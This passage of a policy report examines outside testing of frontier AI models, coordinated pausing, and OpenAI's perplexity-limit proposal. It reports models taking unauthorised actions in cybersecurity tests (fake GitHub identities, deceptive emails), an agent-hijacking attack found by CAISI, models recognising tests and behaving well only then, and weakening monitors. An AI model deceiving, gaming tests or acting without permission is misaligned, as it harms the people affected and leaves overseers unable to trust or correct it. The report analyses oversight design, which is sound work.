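| Access | An interface to the model | Anything from an interface to a desk and internal systems | Early versions, and variants with some safeguards removed |
| Funding | Its own revenue | Donations in METR's case; unsettled for the field as a whole | Public money |
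| Conflict of interest | Sells a rival product | Needs the developer's permission to return | Answers to politicians who may want the industry to grow |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the agreement between the companies | Varies by contract | Can publish, but may keep tests or findings classified |

### Whether competitors would keep each other honest

A competitor has advantages as a tester. Its staff build frontier models, it can pay for its own tests, and it does not need the developer's goodwill to stay in business. It can also win customers from the developer by exposing a flaw. Musk's expectation that competitors will "keep each other honest" relies on this incentive, which would probably make them search hard for flaws.

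The same incentive makes their reports harder to trust. If reporting a serious weakness can delay a competitor's launch, a company has reason to exaggerate a minor one. It could do this without lying, by not reading the test transcripts. OpenAI caught its grader's errors in 2025 by reading them, and if a company skipped that step, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had been careless or malicious.

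Competitors could also be too gentle. A company that expects a harsh report on its own model soon has reason to go easy on another company's, even if the companies never discuss it. Problems would be harder to keep quiet in Musk's group of eight or nine than between two companies, since any member could disclose them and take the credit. But all the members benefit if the public believes that frontier models are safe enough to sell.

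Neither problem was obvious in the 2025 exchange, where each company praised and criticised aspects of the other's models. But the conditions were easy, because criticism of an older model harms its developer much less than criticism that delays a launch. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* noted that both companies had since released newer models, which they said had improved.

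Early access also gives a competitor a commercial advantage, even if its tests find nothing. If it sees a model two weeks before customers do, it can change the timing of its own release or prepare a matching feature. Companies already police each other's use of their products. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use in the same month that the two companies published the results of testing each other's models.

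Competitors also vary in how seriously they take safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of external testers. A company with poor practices can still spot faults in a competitor's model, but its judgement of how serious those faults are will carry less weight.

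Competitors therefore look better suited to finding flaws than to deciding whether a flaw should stop a release. A neutral party would have to check their findings first, and Musk's plan does not include one.

### Evaluators that the developer chooses

METR, a non-profit evaluator that works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, has gone further than most to keep its funding separate from the companies. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on donations and refuses money from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

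Donations may not support a whole industry of evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that the field needs "a viable business model". Some evaluators already have closer commercial ties to developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

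An evaluator can also end up reviewing its own work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had also helped develop several of the tests Anthropic used to assess the biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a profile of the organisation, *SecureBio*. SecureBio would be poorly placed to notice anything those tests missed.

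Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. METR and Redwood Research jointly investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters, they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Every evaluator that works by invitation faces the same pressure.

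Testers sometimes criticise a lab despite this pressure. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey used as evidence. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access five months later, so harsh criticism does not necessarily end a relationship. METR can also test some models without the developer's permission, and lists its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement.

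### The negotiations over publication

Before September 2026, publication terms varied by project. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the four developers covered in a report that spring could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had stricter terms. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

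In his September essay, as Ough (2026) recounts in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give an outside team desks, access badges and access to its training and safety procedures. The team could publish its main findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control, and could also report what access it had not received. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

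Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for such evaluators to have, at a minimum, control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

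The companies sought more control in private than they had proposed in public. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October to protect their trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

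OpenAI had not followed that practice in a project it ran that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

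Anthropic published firmer terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

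Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and SecureBio is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR's.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The working conditions may be similar, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can be asked to leave, which a bank cannot do with its inspectors.

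The first major test of the new terms came in November, when METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk". Readers learned METR's conclusion and knew that important evidence was missing, but could not check the reasoning. That is an improvement on the summer project at OpenAI, where METR could not have told readers that evidence was missing.

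### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

During these negotiations, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей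 безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said OpenAI had never fired anyone for that, and repeated the company's commitment to embedding outside assessors.

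Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was because, it says, it keeps employment matters private. The three researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own account. OpenAI may well have had a legitimate reason to act, since a company that lets evaluators see confidential material still needs rules about how its staff share it.

CNBC quoted Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account of events. Whoever is right, employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, including things they are allowed to say.

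### What OpenAI's assessors can do

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November, and they fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals, few employees are likely to volunteer bad news on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships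 over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often also approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come largely from the companies' announcements. The magazine also found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

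Under the terms Apollo published, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The terms protect Apollo's ability to publish unfavourable findings reasonably well when they come from documents and test results, but much less when they come from employees.

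Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second project, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model. thezvi welcomed the choice of the four evaluators but noted that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### Why access is not enough

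Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes its point in the title. After a company lets evaluators in, someone still has to make sure the results are useful. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders have examined its systems even if they had too little time, the wrong records or a narrow question.

A reader who knew only that outside researchers had "access" in the Hugging Face investigation would have overestimated how much they could check. METR and Redwood first had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six over three visits. According to Reuters, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents'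 work was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. The investigators disclosed this, and their report was still the best outside account of the incident.

One remedy is to grade the evidence. AVERI, the institute that took part in Google's double-blind test, published a framework with 47 co-authors that defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such a scale could help readers tell a quick test through an interface from a deep audit. AVERI also shows how hard it is to find experts without industry ties, since its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

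### Testing by government institutes

Two public bodies test frontier models by agreement with developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Neither sells AI models or depends on a developer for its budget.

They have found serious flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with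 US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it internal policy documents, versions of the models with some protections removed, and some access to the models' reasoning. This was deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. The two sides met weekly, and the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. But OpenAI chose which examples to publish, and a company is more likely to publicise flaws it has already fixed.

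The UK institute can also publish embarrassing findings, including about its own tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by models against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safety filters, which shows that public testers can cause harm too.

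The American arrangement is more secret. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It allowed them to classify the tests used to decide which models count as frontier models, and gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The administration presented the framework to leading AI companies in early August, and those at the meeting agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework.

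Nolan pieced together the framework's main terms from people familiar with it and from other reports. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. That is two to four times as long as Musk would give competitors. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail. Besides restricting public release, the framework reportedly limits the company's own employees' use of the model during the review. Musk's plan does not restrict internal use.

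It apparently covers only closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so would leave out Chinese models that worry US officials.

Critics objected to the framework for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favours stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, feared that the framework would amount to an arbitrary licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in the open. All three objections concern secrecy or arbitrary power, which are problems for voluntary schemes as well as compulsory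 ones.

### What a tester can stop

No tester in these arrangements can order a company to hold back a model. A competitor can warn of a danger, an embedded evaluator can publish a finding, and CAISI and the UK institute can report a flaw to the developer and to their governments. But a developer that tests voluntarily can decline to submit a model, or release it despite a bad result. CAISI's position was also weak. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation of CAISI among the things Congress should provide.

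The US government has stronger powers, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in the summer. But the people who run the tests don't hold those powers, and no public rule links a bad test result to their use.

Because evaluators cannot block a release, their influence comes mainly from what they can tell customers, investors and legislators. This makes a company's right to approve their reports more important. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Musk's xAI signed it, and so has accepted outside testing in principle. But the one-page accord does not specify how evaluators should work, so each developer can still negotiate its own terms.

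## From a warning to a halted release

Because testers cannot order a developer to hold back a model, a test result leads to a pause only if developers have settled beforehand which results count, who must stop, what work must stop, and what would let them start again. Musk's plan leaves all of this open. Two other designs go further. A 2023 paper proposed that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on training that could apply before anyone had found a danger.

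### A five-step plan for pausing together

The fullest design is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause their own related activities.
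4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

This pause is wider than the one Musk has in mind. It covers research and development, so it could stop training or internal use as well as a release. It also applies to companies whose own models have not failed any test, since a competitor doing similar work may be close to creating the same ability.

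The two plans would therefore give a company different incentives to report a flaw in a competitor's model. Under Musk's plan, the company may delay its rival while continuing its own work. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, it would have to pause its related work too. That reduces the benefit of exaggerating a flaw, but it also gives the company a reason to keep quiet about an alarming one.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions of the plan, which differ in what makes a developer stop.

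| Version | Why a developer would pause | Closest proposal or arrangement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Pausing is voluntary, but carrying on would attract criticism | Musk's plan, until the government steps in |
| Agreement between developers | It has agreed with other developers to pause under certain conditions | OpenAI's proposal for common limits |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them have agreed to pause if any model fails | METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither has agreed to pause on its findings |
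| Legal duty | The law requires it to run evaluations and pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities | The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, and Amodei's proposed law |

Public pressure works only if the public learns about the failed test, and in 2026 developers and governments kept many of the relevant findings confidential. With an agreement between developers, each company would at least know what the others expect of it, though a company could still leave. A shared auditor would apply one standard to everyone and have no rival product to sell, but anything it missed would go unnoticed at every company. A legal duty would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Alaga and Schuett concluded that coordinated pausing was promising but faced practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

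### How many warnings should stop a release

If several competitors test the same model, they will sometimes disagree, so developers need a rule for how many warnings it takes to stop a release. Suppose, for example, that four testers work independently. Each has a 30% chance of catching a real flaw in a dangerous model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one.

If one warning is enough to halt a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all four testers miss the flaw. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, so the group catches 76% of dangerous models. But it would also needlessly stop 19% of safe models, because all four testers stay silent about a safe model only 81% of the time.

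If two warnings are required, a release goes ahead when only one tester objects. This happens with 41% of dangerous models, so the share caught falls from 76% to 35%. It also happens with 17% of safe models, which reduces the share wrongly stopped to 1.4%.

Musk's list of companies implies more testers, perhaps seven for each model, and the same arithmetic then gives better results.

| Testers | Warnings needed | Dangerous models caught | Safe models stopped |
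|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 76% | 19% |
| 4 | 2 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 1 | 92% | 30% |
| 7 | 2 | 67% | 4.4% |

The share of models that are dangerous also matters. If one in ten is, four testers with a one-warning rule would halt about 24 of every 100 releases, and roughly 17 of those models would be safe. Developers who saw that two out of three pauses were unnecessary would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. With a two-warning rule, the testers would halt about five releases, and only one of those models would be safe.

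False alarms do even more harm in a coordinated pause because they stop every developer, so a rule that looks reasonable for one company's release could be intolerable for an industry. Suppose eight developers each submit one safe model to four testers. With a one-warning rule, there is an 81% chance that at least one model sets off a false alarm and the whole group pauses unnecessarily. With a two-warning rule, the chance is 11%.

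A two-stage scheme could avoid much of this problem. One warning would start a short hold while a second tester looked for the reported flaw. That tester should have a much better than 30% chance of finding it, because it would know where to look. The pause would be extended only if the second tester confirmed the flaw. Developers would still lose some days to false alarms, but they would not dismiss a real danger just because only one company had thought to test for it.

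All these figures assume that the testers work independently, which in practice they would not fully do. If all four ran the same test harness, they would ask the same questions and miss the same things. At the extreme, four testers would catch 30% of dangerous models, the same as one tester, however many warnings the rule required.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, the shared harness might be unable to detect half of all flaws, while each tester catches 60% of the rest. Each tester still catches 30% overall, but together they catch 49% of dangerous models under a one-warning rule, down from 76%. The two-warning rule catches 41%, slightly more than before, because testers who look in the same places confirm each other's findings more often.

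Testers can also confirm each other's mistakes. If four companies used an automated grader with the faults that OpenAI found in its own in 2025, all four might report the same harmless answer as dangerous. Separate harnesses reduce this risk, which supports Musk's suggestion that each company run its own tests. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could still fool every tester.

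### Who settles a disputed warning

The developer will sometimes dispute a warning, perhaps correctly, and somebody has to decide who is right. Musk's plan at first leaves this decision to the developer, which has the most to lose from a delay. The competitor that issued the warning would be no more impartial. A vote among the other competitors would dilute any one company's bias, but they would all benefit from a rival's delay.

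The obvious alternative within a private scheme is a neutral auditor. Amodei would go further. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that his proposed law would have government agencies or licensed independent organisations test models, and would let a regulator ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

Whether the developer can release the model during the dispute may matter as much as who settles it. The developer has good reason to prolong the dispute if it can release the model in the meantime, and its competitors have good reason to prolong it if the developer has to wait. A fixed deadline would limit both tactics, provided the auditor had enough staff to read the transcripts in time.

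The auditor also needs the tester's evidence, including the exact prompts, to try to reproduce the problem. The developer would want to see the prompts too, but each warning would then use up some of the tester's secret questions. The tester could limit the loss by keeping similar questions in reserve to check the developer's fix.

### How long a pause lasts and what ends it

Amodei has proposed both pauses that last for a fixed period and pauses that last until the developer meets a condition. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

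Fixed periods are easy to understand and give everyone a date to plan around, but some problems take longer to fix than others. Sixty days might be far too long for a faulty filter and far too short for a model that deceives its developers.

Amodei said Anthropic would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January, UA.News reported. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, and that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the new one. This is a fair criticism of any pause that a company both declares and ends by itself. An embedded evaluator could confirm the dates fairly easily, but would find it harder to judge whether the security work is adequate unless the company had defined "adequate" in writing at the start.

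The evidence needed to end a pause depends on what caused it. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may be unable to remove the knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities, so it would more likely add filters or restrict who can use the model. Testers would then need to attack those safeguards and see how often they fail, because repeating the original test with the filters off wouldn't show whether the safeguards work.

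If the model deceived people or acted without permission, the developer would probably train it to stop. Passing the original test afterwards would be weak evidence that the training worked, because the model may have learned only to avoid that particular behaviour or to recognise that test. New scenarios would provide better evidence, especially if the tester had not shown them to the developer. Records of the model doing real work inside the company would be better still, but the company could not collect them during a strict pause on internal use.

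Even this may not be enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and that this is unlikely to change soon. If he is right, a pause that requires such evidence has no foreseeable end. Developers under commercial pressure would then either abandon the pause or accept weaker evidence than they had promised to require. None of the 2026 proposals deals convincingly with this problem.

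### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Another weakness of a pause triggered by a failed test is that somebody must have thought of the right test. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a different trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would track how well their models predict text and agree not to exceed a set score until they could better understand and monitor what their models do.

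He chose perplexity as the measure, which shows how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, a developer takes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages it over the whole text. Lower scores mean better predictions.

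With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and 0.70 means about 50%. These scores are for text that is fairly easy to predict. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that OpenAI measures them on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

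Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and code. Pachocki believes this stage produces most of a model's intelligence and later techniques mainly put it to use. He published OpenAI's scores from GPT-3.5 onwards to support this view. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he links to those scores.

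| Log-perplexity | Model | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model, not named | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, of a kind Pachocki cannot predict |

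The score fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A fall of 0.06 to 0.08 from the model that solved the mathematical problems would reach the range that worries him. Equal falls may not mean equal progress, though. Mint's *Explained* includes his warning that some of any text is impossible to predict and that nobody knows how much. As models approach the floor this sets, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Developers setting a series of limits would have to place them ever closer together without knowing where the floor is.

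Pachocki wants to act now because AI may soon speed up the research that lowers the score. He thinks a surge of fundamental pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. AI would probably help with safety research too, but he doubts that safety research would keep up. His concern comes partly from OpenAI's recent experience. Free Press Journal reported that the company's scores improved much faster in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

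### The number and the condition that are missing

Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit. Mint reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. A cautious group would presumably set it above 0.70, so that its members stop before the new abilities arrive. But a model at about 0.76 already exists, which leaves little room for such a limit.

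The forecast is also uncertain. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi accepts his account of the mathematical results but doubts that it shows the lower score caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The range is best read as an extrapolation from a few past jumps.

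The condition for going past the limit is also unfinished. Pachocki wants developers to reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects the current monitors to become less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

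Waiting for this is sensible, because a developer that cannot tell what its model is doing can hardly show that the model is safe. But someone would still have to define what counts as a successor and decide whether a new monitor was good enough, and a company that has invested heavily in a larger model would want to approve the monitor.

Pachocki separately wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range by the time anyone first uses them. They would also agree on how to attack each other's safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers could do both even if they never agreed on a limit.

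A limit of this kind has two advantages over Musk's plan. A developer can measure the score while still training the model, long before releasing it or even using it much internally. And nobody has to accuse a competitor, because each company stops based on its score alone. This only works if the same score means the same thing at every company.

### Why two companies' scores do not match

It does not, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day of the proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its average loss per token looks lower.

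Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 700. One developer's software divides the document into 1,000 tokens, so its model scores 700 ÷ 1,000, or 0.70 per token. The other developer's software divides it into 1,300 tokens, so its model scores 0.54. By the raw scores, the first model has only just reached Pachocki's range and the second is far past it, even though both predict the document equally well.

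A company could also exploit this by switching to longer tokens. If it divided the document into only 900 tokens, its score would rise to 0.78, and it would appear well short of the limit even though its model was no worse.

The solution is to divide the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the document's length in bytes or characters. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte of computer storage. If the document is 4,000 bytes long, both models score 0.175 per byte, or about 0.25 bits per byte in the unit researchers normally use. Companies can use either bytes or characters, as long as they all count the same one on the same text.

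Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They were right that the mathematics was easy, and Pachocki had listed comparison between labs as a difficulty. But Davidmanheim's complaint was about fairness. He thought a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule must be adjusted to be fair to them.

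OpenAI's own scores may have the same problem. thezvi notes a concern that the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and generally needs fewer tokens, so the change could have hidden some of the progress OpenAI's models made afterwards.

### What a common unit leaves unsolved

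Companies would still need a common text. OpenAI's sample is its own private code, which a competitor cannot use without permission. Microsoft got permission, but it has a long partnership with OpenAI, and xAI would be less likely to get it. A public text would be easier to share, but models might learn it during training. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of texts and run the measurement in a secure enclave, as Google's double-blind pilot did with test questions.

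The choice of text may matter less than it seems. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, objected that OpenAI's newer models get more training on code, so a score based on code could exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. He tested them on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all published after the models' training data ended. The scores agreed closely, and his main result did not depend on which text he used.

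A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, and they let it reason at length before it answers. Both can make the model far more capable without changing its perplexity score.

Ivanov estimated how much this matters using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected their perplexity scores for differences in tokens and measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the overall rate for the best downloadable models of the period, which improved by 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval for the percentage: 35% to 75%).

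If this holds for frontier models, a limit on perplexity would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move money and staff into the later stages, which might speed those up. Or they might run out of ways to improve the same underlying model in those stages. He cannot settle this with his data, because nobody was following a limit at the time.

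OpenAI's history suggests the same weakness. According to thezvi, the company's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Reasoning models arrived during those years. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go much below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the models OpenAI built in that period.

Companies could also worsen their scores on purpose, since a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to make their models seem less capable, the opposite of the incentive on a leaderboard. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A real company would be subtler, and Stein-Perlman thinks it could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim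 agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thinks most of the alternative measures would be easier to manipulate.

Stein-Perlman's broader objection is that limiting the models a company trains does not stop its research. The company would keep finding better methods during the pause and could use them all as soon as it ended. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use, or make them wait before deploying a model. But unlike a perplexity limit, a computing cap would not cover a company that found a way to train a better model with the same computers. thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone because so much recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

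### How competitors responded

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded within a day. He supported OpenAI's disclosure and published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which he said was about level with the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and divides text into the same tokens. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte on different texts. He promised to share Microsoft's progress in pretraining, a smaller commitment than agreeing to stop at a limit.

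Anthropic took longer. thezvi called on it to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity was a poor measure, but thought that securities law might keep it silent until 14 December because it had just sold shares to the public. It replied on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, published its scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

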